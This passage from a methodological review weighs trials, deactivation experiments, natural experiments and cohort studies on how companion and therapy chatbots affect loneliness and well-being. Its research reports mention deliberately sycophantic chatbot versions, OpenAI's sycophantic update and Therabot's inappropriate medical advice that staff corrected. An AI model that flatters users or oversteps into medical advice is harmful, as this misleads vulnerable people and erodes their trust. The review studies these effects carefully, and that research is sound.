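These trials were designed mainly to detect changes in averages. Medical trials also record adverse events, which are bad things that happen to individual participants, whether or not the treatment caused them, and trials of therapy chatbots have begun to do the same. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College for people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Of 210 adults, 106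 got Therabot for eight weeks, with daily reminders for the first four, and the rest went on a waiting list.

Symptoms fell significantly more among people using Therabot than among those on the waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety. These percentages compare people with their own starting scores, so they include any recovery that would have happened anyway. People on a waiting list also know they are getting no treatment from the trial, and the researchers call for a comparison with an active treatment.

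During the trial, staff read the conversations. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies from Therabot, such as medical advice. At the same rate, a million similar patients would need about 140,000 interventions. The trial therefore tested Therabot under clinicians' supervision, and the results might be different without it.

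The company Woebot Health ran a more cautious trial, reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025). The trial compared a version of the company's chatbot that used generative AI with one that followed fixed rules, among 160 adults over two weeks. It excluded anyone with a suicide plan or intent, or an attempt in the past year. The researchers looked for adverse events in both the conversations and surveys, and had rules for stopping the trial if something serious happened. They found no serious events, but with 81 people using the generative version, the risk could still be as high as almost 4%.

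The participants did not know which version they had. About 66% of those with generative AI guessed correctly, as did 34% of those without it. If everyone had to choose one or the other, about two-thirds of each group believed they had generative AI, so their guesses were no better than chance. Researchers who compare two versions can therefore avoid the expectation effects that are a problem in trials where people give up Facebook.

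*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review, found that no study had defined what counted as an adverse event and only two reported formal monitoring. In trials of social effects, the definition should include break-ups, lost jobs and new delusions as well as self-harm. Researchers should ask every group about these events in the same way, because some relationships will end in any four-week period, with or without a chatbot.

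### Explaining the apparent conflicts

| Trial | People and length | Groups | Main result | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Text or two voices; three kinds of topic | No significant effect of condition (revised version) | No chatbot |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Five doses of friendliness; two kinds of topic; memory or none | More attachment with friendly versions, same psychological health | Randomised group with little or no chatbot use |
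| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, three weeks | Replika or word games | No significant difference in social health | Human contact |
| Li | 296, two weeks | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | Clear fall in loneliness only with the student | No daily task |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no AI task | Sycophancy lowered satisfaction with social contact, not its amount | Ordinary, unmodified chatbot |
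| Heinz and colleagues | 210, eight weeks | Therabot or waiting list | Fewer symptoms with Therabot | Another treatment |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Li's students did as well with a chatbot as with a journal, and worse than with a human partner, so the same trial can support "chatbots do no harm" or "chatbots are worse than people". Outside the trial, a chatbot's effect depends on what people would otherwise do with the time. Suppose a fifth of someone's chatbot use replaces texting with a person and the rest replaces something as solitary as a journal. If the effects add up, loneliness falls by about 0.2 × (9 − 2) = 1.4 percentage points less than it would have without the chatbot. None of these trials could estimate the real share, because the researchers decided how participants spent the time.

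Differences in timing explain more of the disagreement between short experiments and longer trials, and the results of both can be correct. Kirk and colleagues also found that friendly chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month and psychological health did not improve.

Kirk and colleagues found that friendliness did not affect social health, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy made social contact less satisfying. This conflict is harder to reconcile, since friendly steering also made the chatbot more sycophantic. The difference may arise because half of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed policy, where a chatbot has little opportunity to take the user's side against a friend. Their score for social health also combined answers about loneliness and the number of people in regular contact, which probably change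 more slowly than satisfaction with the past week's conversations. The drop in satisfaction could be an early sign of changes that a loneliness scale would show only after a year, or a chance finding on one of many outcomes. Only a longer trial can distinguish these explanations.

Chatbot use was low in every trial where researchers recorded or prescribed it. Nobody in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged more than 28 minutes a day, and Therabot's patients used it for about 6 hours over four weeks, or about 13 minutes a day. The trials give good evidence about short daily chats but almost none about spending whole evenings with a companion chatbot.

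The trials also used old chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Steering vectors require access to a model's internal workings, so outside researchers can use them only on openly available models, as Kirk and colleagues did, but companies could use them on their own models.

### People left out of the trials

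None of these trials included children. Kirk and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues and both teams testing therapy chatbots recruited only adults. Guingrich and Graziano's youngest participant was 18, and Li's participants were university students. The average age in Fang and colleagues' trial was 40. Fourteen-year-olds are still learning how to make up after a quarrel, so a finding that adults' friendships survive a month of chatbot use doesn't show whether theirs would.

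Too few trials have included older people to show whether chatbots reduce their loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a meta-analysis, found three randomised trials that measured loneliness, with 190 participants in total. The combined estimate was a fall in loneliness of 0.67 SD, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.57 SD to a rise of 1.23 SD, so the true effect could be a very large benefit or a very large harm. Better evidence would be useful because Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, thinks that chatbots might be more valuable to isolated elderly people than to students surrounded by potential friends.

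Leaving out people at high risk protects them, but it can also make a product look safer than it is. If a share q of users is at high risk, then

average effect on all users = (1 − q) × effect on the others + q × effect on those at high risk.

Suppose that 2% of users are at high risk and a chatbot makes them 1 SD lonelier, with no effect on anyone else. A trial that excludes them would find no effect, and including them in proportion would raise the average effect to only 0.02 SD, which is too small for almost any trial to detect. Researchers therefore need to recruit high-risk users deliberately, in large enough numbers to analyse separately, and with clinical staff available. The Therabot trial shows that this can be done with people who have a diagnosis.

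### Assigned use and chosen use

Many people in these trials would not have chosen to use a companion chatbot. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 71.5% had never used one. Shi and colleagues tested how much choice matters in two experiments with people who had recently had an emotional experience. Participants first said whether they would rather discuss it with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one of the two for five minutes. Only those who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a human's.

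The average effect of a chatbot on people who would choose one, E[Y1 − Y0 | would choose it], can differ from the average effect on everyone, E[Y1 − Y0]. A trial that assigns everyone a chatbot may therefore underestimate the comfort that willing users get from it and their attachment to it. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had wanted a human. A four-week trial could estimate both average effects by asking for preferences before randomising.

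Assigned use also adds to people's existing habits. Almost half of Fang and colleagues' participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, and for them the trial mostly added a few minutes. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their group without AI nothing to do between surveys, so its members could presumably keep using their own chatbots. Comparisons with this group therefore test the effect of 12 extra conversations rather than the effect of using AI at all. A deactivation trial instead starts from people's ordinary use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, that use was mainly for productivity for 84.4% of participants.

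### Exposing people to a suspected harm

Kirk et al. and Ibrahim et al. deliberately gave people chatbots that they suspected were harmful. Both teams had ethics board approval and participants' informed consent. Kirk et al. also provided a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers. Participants pressed it only for technical problems. At the end, the researchers explained the purpose of the study and offered advice on relationships with AI.

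Participants can't give fully informed consent, because a participant who knows she has the sycophantic version will discount its praise. Some effects may also outlast the trial. Kirk and colleagues left people more interested in AI companionship than they would otherwise have been, and the debriefing may not have reversed that. Researchers can also misjudge which version needs the closest monitoring. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% of those with the other versions.

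Even so, these two trials seem easy to defend. The researchers did not know whether the versions they tested were harmful, the daily exposure was short, and people could already use similarly friendly or flattering chatbots elsewhere. About 800 people used Kirk and colleagues' friendly versions for a month, and they were monitored and had the right to stop. By contrast, OpenAI released its sycophantic update to users in general, who had not agreed to take part in a test.

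These trials become harder to defend the more chatbot use they require. No ethics board should let researchers ask a contented person to spend three hours a night for a year with a chatbot they believe will isolate her. Researchers could instead test a remedy, as Orben and Matias propose, by recruiting adults who already spend that long with a chatbot and giving a random half of them a less flattering version. The same approach could work for teenagers who already use chatbots, if their parents consent. Nobody in such a trial would face more of the suspected harm than before, but people given the less flattering version might miss the old one, so researchers would have to watch for distress in that group too.

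## Studies of what happens when access is taken away

Researchers can estimate how regular users' usual chatbot habits affect them by taking the chatbots away. They can't assign someone three years of everyday ChatGPT use, but they can interrupt the habit in people who already have it. Dolan reports in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (2026) that AI assistants were already common when Dora Zhao's team at Stanford University planned its experiment, and that Zhao wanted to study sustained use rather than adoption. Adoption trials will also become harder to run as non-users become scarcer.

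### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026 for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. All used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had held an account for at least a month, and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. They included the one-day break to make the purpose of the study harder to guess and to keep dropout similar in the two groups.

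A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. People who followed the rules earned a bonus of $80 for the two weeks or $5.71 for the day. Everyone answered surveys before, during and at the end of the two weeks, plus 11 short daily questionnaires about mood, socialising and work.

| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group | Statistically significant |
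|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 SD | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 SD | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 SD | No |
| Time spent socialising (daily reports) | +0.13 SD | No, but the gap widened over the two weeks |
| Time spent working (daily reports) | −0.05 SD | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 SD | Yes |

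The break had no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being. The change in loneliness was about as large as the effects on mood in the Facebook deactivation trials.

Most participants used AI mainly for work and errands, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. A chatbot may therefore isolate people who never use it for company, by answering questions they would otherwise have asked someone they know. Some participants said they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues during the break. But participants mentioned turning to people instead of AI in only 7.7% of the written answers, and reported little or no change in their social lives in 42.3%.

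The effect of stopping was larger for people with older accounts, but it did not grow with daily use. This doesn't fit well with the idea that each hour spent with AI replaces time with other people, since the heaviest users should then have gained most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. People may also estimate their daily use too poorly for a link to appear.

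### Testing the result

The researchers designed the study to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD. Measuring everyone several times let them detect a smaller one, but barely. The p-value of 0.028 implies a standard error of about 0.045 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01 SD. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, about four in five such trials would miss it, and the rest would on average overestimate it by a factor of more than two. The main analysis also differed from the preregistered one, which compared only the first and last surveys. A check closer to the original plan gave an estimate of similar size and direction.

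The one-day break did not equalize dropout. The final survey was completed by 85.9% of the two-week group and 74.3% of the one-day group, perhaps because the one-day group had less money to wait for. Dropout could create a false effect if the people who left the one-day group were becoming less lonely than those who stayed. In a simple comparison of finishers, the loneliness of those who left would need to have fallen by 0.39 SD more (0.10 / 0.257) than that of those who stayed to account for the whole difference, assuming that dropouts from the two-week group resembled its finishers. A gap that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could still explain part of the result.

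Participants knew how long they had to stop, and some may have expected a break from screens to do them good. But a general expectation of feeling better should have raised their mood scores too, and it didn't. The follow-up gives more reason for doubt, because the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group (0.43 SD less), but the difference was small and not significant among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records. The records may have been too variable to show a real difference. Or participants may have shifted their answers towards what they thought the researchers wanted, in which case they may have done the same when asked about loneliness.

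The trial may also underrepresent heavy users, since someone who spends every evening with a companion chatbot is probably among the least likely to give it up for $40 a week. Of those in the two-week group who finished, 81% kept to the full break, so complete abstinence might have a slightly larger effect than the trial measured. The extension could not detect the use of another assistant's phone app, so the researchers had to rely on participants to report it.

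### Whether stopping undoes the effects of starting

It is tempting to conclude that AI had made these people 0.10 SD lonelier. That follows only if a person who stops ends up as she would have been had she never started. With L for average loneliness,

L(using) − L(never used) = [L(using) − L(stopped)] + [L(stopped) − L(never used)].

A deactivation trial estimates L(using) − L(stopped). The remaining term, L(stopped) − L(never used), is the effect of past use that remains after people stop, and it could be positive or negative. Friends who drifted away over three years won't all come back in a fortnight, so the trial could understate the harm. Withdrawal could also make it understate the harm. A coffee drinker who stops may get a headache, but that doesn't mean coffee prevents headaches in people who have never drunk it. The trial could instead overstate the harm, because a woman who suddenly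 loses her assistant may phone her brother about a tax form, whereas if she had never used AI she would have found a good website long ago.

At the follow-up, after people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness between the groups was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered. This estimate is too imprecise to show that the effect grew, but it gives no sign that the effect faded. That is evidence against the idea that loneliness depends only on present use, because the difference should then have shrunk. Perhaps the break taught some people to ask others for help. Researchers could test this by randomly varying the length of the break and by running a matching trial in which non-users start using the same assistant.

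### Forced changes as natural experiments

Companies sometimes remove or change a chatbot. This affects heavy users who would never join a deactivation trial, and the users don't choose the date. When people do choose, they often quit when their lives are already changing. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes a common pattern of teenagers moving away from Character.AI once they had new people to spend time with. If they then felt better, the reason might be the new friends rather than quitting.

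A forced change usually affects all users at once, which leaves no comparison group. Researchers can use an interrupted time series instead, projecting the earlier trend forward and measuring how far the outcome departs from it:

expected level on day t after the change = a + bt + θ + ψt.

Here a + bt continues the old trend, θ is the sudden jump and ψ is the change in slope. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this method to 19 changes, using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. It adjusted for trends in unaffected forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. On average, the odds that a post contained anxious language jumped by 10.1% and the odds of suicidal language by 11.5%, though the interval for suicidal language just included zero. If 2% of posts had contained suicidal language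 before, this rise would bring the share to about 2.2%. Language expressing stress also jumped, then declined slightly day by day.

These figures describe forums rather than individual people, so they can rise without anyone becoming more distressed. Suppose 20 of a forum's 1,000 members are distressed and everyone posts once a day, so 2% of posts show distress. If the distressed members post three times a day after an unpopular update and the others post twice, the share rises to about 3%. Do and colleagues also selected many of the changes partly because users had protested, so the average reaction is probably stronger than the reaction to a typical update.

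On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February. Posts containing terms related to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65%. Negative posts increased far more than in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update, so the season and ordinary complaints about updates don't explain the rise well. But the number of posts per day also quadrupled, and the researchers accept that this comparison can't establish causation.

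In a follow-up experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update to their companion. Those who imagined it turning cold expected to mourn it at 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for those who imagined it staying the same. When users who imagined a cold companion also had the option to restore the old version, the rating was 39. Because users were randomly assigned to these scenarios, the experiment is good evidence about what people expect to feel, which may differ from what they do feel.

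Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025, that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, dates the ban from November 25. Much of the evidence about its effects is testimony. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reports that some users supported stronger protection for minors but described a total ban as the loss of a way of coping, and asked for alternatives and time to adjust.

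The age limit offers a much better comparison than a forum can. Users just under 18 lost open-ended chat and users just over 18 kept it, though the two groups are otherwise much alike. The ban leaks, however. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes weak enforcement that makes it easy to sign up with a false age. Researchers can allow for this by dividing:

effect of losing access = difference in loneliness / difference in the share who lost access.

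If the ban actually ended use for 40% of the younger group, and that group as a whole became 0.04 SD less lonely than the older group, the effect on those who stopped would be 0.10 SD. Incomplete compliance means the study needs a larger sample, because detecting a difference of 0.04 SD takes about 9,800 people per group. Turning 18 also brings other changes, such as leaving school, so researchers would need to subtract the difference in loneliness between the two age groups before the ban.

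**GPT-4o, 2025 and 2026.** OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days, and retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. The two removals affected different groups. Many people who lost GPT-4o in August had never chosen it, because it had been the default model. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day by the time it was retired. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that month, so this could have been several hundred thousand people, and they were probably among the most attached to it.

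In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X from the campaign to keep the model. The posts show in detail what users wanted, but include no measure of their well-being before the change. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* is an analysis of 1,482 posts from the August protest, written by only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many protesters were also angry at losing the choice of model, and that anger is not evidence that the model had helped or harmed them.

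The retirement of GPT-4o also didn't end people's exposure to chatbots. ChatGPT users still had its newer models, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people built their own versions of GPT-4o before it was retired. Even perfect data would mostly show the effect of replacing one chatbot with another.

### Distress at loss and harm from use

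Users' grief at losing a chatbot shows that they valued it, but not whether it was good for them. For example, two Replika users might post the same despairing message on February 4. One, who had nobody else to talk to, might still be worse off six months later. The other, who had let her friendships lapse, might start phoning people again after three bad weeks. The chatbot would have been helping the first user and harming the second, but a study that ended after 14 days would count them as the same.

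Trials also show that people's distress at losing a chatbot can differ from its effect on their well-being. In the steering-vector trial, people grew sadder as their month with the chatbot ended, even though its friendliness had not measurably changed their psychological health. The fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found is therefore consistent with the distress on Reddit. Their participants agreed to a short break from a tool they used mostly for work, whereas many Replika users lost part of a relationship without warning or a date for its return.

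Decisions about release should still consider users' distress at losing a model, because companies eventually change or retire almost every one. Some of this distress may be avoidable. Do and colleagues found that language expressing loneliness rose more when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations. They propose that before making a change, a company should check whether the change removes something a relationship depends on, whether the users are especially vulnerable, whether they have had clear notice, and what help they will get.

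### What earlier surveys could have measured

If regular surveys had already been running, researchers could have followed the same people through each of these changes. On March 24, 2023, Replika let users who had joined before February 1 restore their old companions. Surveys in January, early March and May would have shown whether loneliness and time with friends changed when the feature disappeared and changed back when it returned. For Character.AI, researchers would have needed to survey 16- to 19-year-olds before the October announcement, because four weeks' notice is long enough for distress to begin before the ban took effect.

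Zhang and colleagues came close to having the data to study the ban's effects. They finished their first survey of Character.AI users in September 2025, two months before the ban, and ran the second between August 2025 and May 2026. But they recruited through Prolific, whose participants are adults, so their panel could at best serve as a comparison group for teenagers. They also asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey, so they couldn't calculate how that time changed.

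An ordinary panel would have included far too few GPT-4o users to study the model's retirement. If 0.1% of users chose the model each day, a random sample of a million would include about 1,000 of them. OpenAI could have identified GPT-4o users from its own records and invited them to take part before it announced the retirement. It could also have randomly chosen who lost the model in February and who kept it until May. Nobody would have lost it sooner than under the actual plan, and the users who kept it would have formed the comparison group that the retirement lacked.

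## Cohort studies that follow users and non-users over time

Cohort studies survey the same people regularly, which would have captured the changes at Replika and Character.AI. Because participants decide how to use chatbots, a cohort can include people who spend every evening with a companion chatbot, and it can run for years instead of weeks. But letting participants choose also introduces confounding, which researchers have to plan for from the start.

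### Designing a cohort

The best time to enrol people is before they first use the product. Otherwise researchers can't measure what users were like beforehand, and they will miss people who tried the chatbot, felt worse and quit. In the year-long Character.AI study by Zhang and colleagues, everyone had used the platform for more than a month at the first survey, and 49.5% had used it for more than a year. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but without non-users to compare them with, nobody can tell whether chatbots contributed to the drop. People with lower well-being were also more likely to return for the second survey, which would lower the average even if nobody had changed.

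Researchers should measure loneliness, relationships and time spent with other people at enrolment, then record chatbot use from logs where they can, because people's descriptions of their own use are unreliable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*. They found that 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had had at least one companionship conversation. A cohort study that relied on the question about main reasons would therefore count many companion users as unexposed. It also helps to separate purposes of use. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month cohort study of 3,533 Japanese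 adults, distinguished conversation and advice from programming and translation.

The interval between surveys should be the same for everyone and match how quickly the suspected effect appears and fades. If a chatbot makes people lonely within two weeks and the feeling passes within two months, yearly surveys will miss it. In the year-long Character.AI study, the interval averaged 362.5 days with a standard deviation of 88 days, so some people answered their two surveys in different seasons.

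Researchers also need to keep in touch with people who quit. Of the 439 people who returned in that study, 108 no longer used chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues kept them in the analysis with their use set to zero. Most of those who did not return could not be contacted, because 59.5% of the original participants had left Prolific, the recruitment site. The most intensive users were also less likely to come back. The researchers adjusted for this by modelling who returned, but the model could use only what people had reported in the first survey, so it couldn't account for someone who became too depressed to answer the second. Collecting contact details for participants and a relative of each would have prevented some of the loss.

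### Loneliness as a cause and a result of use

The survey of 1,131 users, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, was cross-sectional and measured well-being only once. The chat histories went back as far as November 2022, but there were no earlier well-being scores to compare them with. People who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively or confided in them a lot. A survey of older adults in Guangzhou, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, found the opposite association, with companion users less lonely than others. It was also cross-sectional, so neither survey can show how chatbots affected their users.

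Folk and Dunn's year-long study is more informative because it followed both users and non-users. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys, spaced four months apart, and 979 answered all four. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes, such as company or advice on life decisions, over the past four months, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents reported some social use.

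In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, people who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next, and people whose use had increased tended to report more isolation four months later. On the broader measure of social connection, low connection predicted later use, but not the reverse. The evidence that loneliness leads to use is therefore stronger than the evidence that use leads to loneliness. The link from use to later isolation, which appeared only on a single question, may reflect a real change in feeling that a more stable measure would show only later, or it may be a false positive. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

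Participants were also asked about major life events. Those who had been through a break-up felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more, so break-ups probably don't explain the link between loneliness and chatbot use. Other events that participants were not asked about could still explain it.

### Change within a person

Suppose Ana, who is rarely lonely, uses a chatbot for company once a month, while Ben, who is often lonely, uses one ten times a month. Comparing them suggests that chatbots and loneliness go together. It is more useful to ask whether Ben becomes lonelier than usual after a period of using the chatbot more than usual.

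The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model is designed to answer that question. As *Adolescents' offline meetings with online contacts* explains, it splits each measurement into a person's typical level and the deviation from that level at a particular time. If u is the deviation in chatbot use and v the deviation in loneliness, then

v(next survey) = a·v(now) + b·u(now) + error

u(next survey) = c·u(now) + d·v(now) + error.

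A positive b means that using a chatbot more than usual predicts being lonelier than usual later, and a positive d means that being lonelier than usual predicts more use later. Both can be positive, in which case chatbot use and loneliness reinforce each other.

Comparing people with each other can suggest a strong effect where a model of changes within each person finds none. *Beyond access*, a study of older Chinese adults, found that people who persistently used digital technology for a narrower range of purposes also had persistently more symptoms of depression, with a correlation of 0.56 between the typical levels. But a change in a person's use did not predict that person's later depression (path estimate −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.10).

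The within-person model needs at least three surveys, and three may not be enough. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes a three-survey study in which this model failed to converge (the software could not find a stable solution). The researchers instead used a simpler model that mixes differences between people with changes within them. In that model, students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

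Two surveys can't separate the two kinds of difference, which limits what the year-long Character.AI study can show. Use at the first survey had almost no direct association with well-being a year later. The negative association that Zhang and colleagues report was indirect. People who started as intensive users tended to remain so, and intensive users at the second survey had lower well-being at that time. Through this indirect path, use 1 SD more intensive at the first survey predicted well-being only 0.03 SD lower at the second. Because the second survey measured use and well-being together, the same pattern would appear if people became unhappy during the year and then turned to the chatbot. The proposed explanation, that chatbots take time away from other people, has the same weakness, since users could have lost touch with friends first.

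Within-person models have limits too, and could miss a slow harm entirely. If Ben's typical loneliness is high because he has relied on chatbots for five years, the model treats it as a stable trait and excludes it from the estimated effect. These models are better suited to effects that come and go over months.

### Imitating a trial that nobody ran

Target trial emulation is a method, developed largely by Hernán and Robins, for making a cohort analysis resemble an experiment. Researchers write down the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then imitate each part of it with their data.

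| Part of the plan | The trial they would have liked | The imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Adults who have never used a companion chatbot | Cohort members who had not used one by the latest survey |
| Comparison | Use one for eight months, or don't | The same, according to logs |
| Assignment | Chance | People's own choice, with adjustment for loneliness, relationships and life events measured beforehand |
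| Start of follow-up | The day of assignment | The day of first use, or a matching date for non-users |
| Outcome | Loneliness after eight months | The same |

Such details have affected results in medical research. Large cohort studies once suggested that hormone therapy after the menopause protected women from heart disease, but a randomised trial found a slight increase in risk. When researchers re-analysed one of the cohorts as if it were a trial, comparing women who started hormones with women who did not, most of the disagreement disappeared.

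Adjustment is difficult when loneliness both drives chatbot use and results from it. Suppose that 1,000 people have never used a companion chatbot and 400 of them are lonely. In every four-month period, 60% of those who are lonely at the start of the period use one, as do 20% of the others. Their chances of being lonely at the end of the period are:

| | Uses the chatbot | Doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|
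| Lonely at the start | 80% | 70% |
| Not lonely at the start | 20% | 10% |

In both rows, the chatbot raises the loneliness rate by 10 percentage points. After four months, 216 of the 360 users (60%) are lonely, compared with 160 of the 640 non-users (25%). This raw gap is 35 points rather than 10 because lonely people were more likely to start using the chatbot. Comparing users and non-users who began equally lonely gives the correct 10 points.

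The same adjustment no longer works over eight months. Loneliness at month four affects who uses the chatbot next, so a comparison that ignores it is misleading: 69% of people who used the chatbot throughout were lonely, against 19% of those who never used it. But loneliness at month four is also partly a result of the first four months of use, so an ordinary regression that adjusts for it leaves out that part of the harm and includes only the 10 points from the second period.

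The solution is to calculate forward one period at a time, a procedure called the g-formula. If p is the share of people who are lonely now, the share four months later is

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) if everyone uses the chatbot, and

0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) if nobody does.

The share starts at 40%. It rises to 44% and then 46.4% if everyone uses the chatbot, and falls to 34% and then 30.4% if nobody does. The true effect after eight months is therefore 16 percentage points, while the raw comparison gives about 50 and the ordinary adjustment gives 10.

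The calculation is correct only if the percentages in the table reflect the chatbot's effect. If recently bereaved people are more likely both to start using a chatbot and to stay lonely, and the researchers did not ask about bereavement, those percentages will be biased, and so will the g-formula's estimate.

### Replika users on Reddit

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close to an imitation trial, using Reddit posts instead of surveys. The researchers followed people who wrote about "my Replika" from a year before their first post in a Replika forum to a year after it. The three comparison groups had posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about films and cute animals. The last group had no natural starting date, so the researchers assigned its members placebo dates with the same spread over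 time as the Replika users' dates.

The researchers then estimated each person's propensity score, the probability of being in the Replika group, from how much the person had previously posted, which words they had used, and how often they had expressed loneliness or depression. They compared people with similar scores, which left 1,984 Replika users, and measured how each group's language changed. The share of posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points more.

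The matching was too loose to settle the question. The groups still differed by up to 0.23 SD on some measured traits. That was within the researchers' limit of 0.25 SD, but more than twice the 0.1 SD effect that a careful trial might look for. Comparing changes over time removes the effects of differences that stay constant, but not the effects of events shortly before someone starts using a chatbot. One of the 18 companion users the researchers interviewed had created a chatbot girlfriend who resembled his partner after she died. A bereavement like his could explain both the chatbot use and the loneliness, and averaging the previous year's posts could easily hide it.

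The starting date is also a problem, because a first post in a Replika forum may come long after first use. Some people may have posted only because they were upset, for instance when Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023. People who tried the app and lost interest probably never wrote about "my Replika", so the comparison leaves them out. An imitation trial would have followed everyone who installed the app from the day they installed it.

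### Teenagers and the shrinking unexposed group

No published study appears to have enrolled children before their first use of a chatbot and then followed them. *New research survey for young users of AI chatbots* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, invited people aged 13 to 25 who had already used a chatbot to answer a 15-minute anonymous survey between July 10 and October 15. It covers emotional support, life advice and possible effects on relationships between children and parents, a subject most studies leave out. But without non-users or repeated measurements, the survey can't show whether chatbots changed those relationships.

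*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* proposes following adolescents with suicidal thoughts, for example after a hospital stay. Short, frequent questionnaires would track how each participant's suicide risk and chatbot use change. The researchers would also record whether participants got treatment, because comfort from a chatbot might lead a teenager to delay seeing a doctor.

New cohort studies need people who don't yet use chatbots, and they are becoming harder to find. Better Internet for Kids' *AI chatbots as everyday companions for young people* (2026) reports that 94% of Austrians aged 11 to 17 use them. At that rate, a cohort of Austrian teenagers would need about 13,900 people to detect a difference of 0.1 SD between users and non-users, compared with about 3,140 if half were non-users. A larger sample also wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the few remaining non-users may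 have unusually strict parents or no phone, and their classmates' use may affect them.

A cohort study could enrol children before most of them use chatbots. Scimex's *Around half of US teens are using AI chatbots* reports that 9.4% of American children use chatbots on their phones at ages 8 and 9, 20.5% at 10 to 12, 42% at 13 and 14, and 50.4% at 15 to 17. If a cohort of 1,000 eight- and nine-year-olds followed this pattern, about 906 would be non-users at the start, and about 326 of them would begin by the age of 13 or 14. The true number would probably be higher, since use is spreading. Researchers could then compare children who start at 11 with similar children who don't start until 13, using only the two years before the second group begins. This is fairer than a comparison with children who never start, although parents' rules would still affect when children begin.

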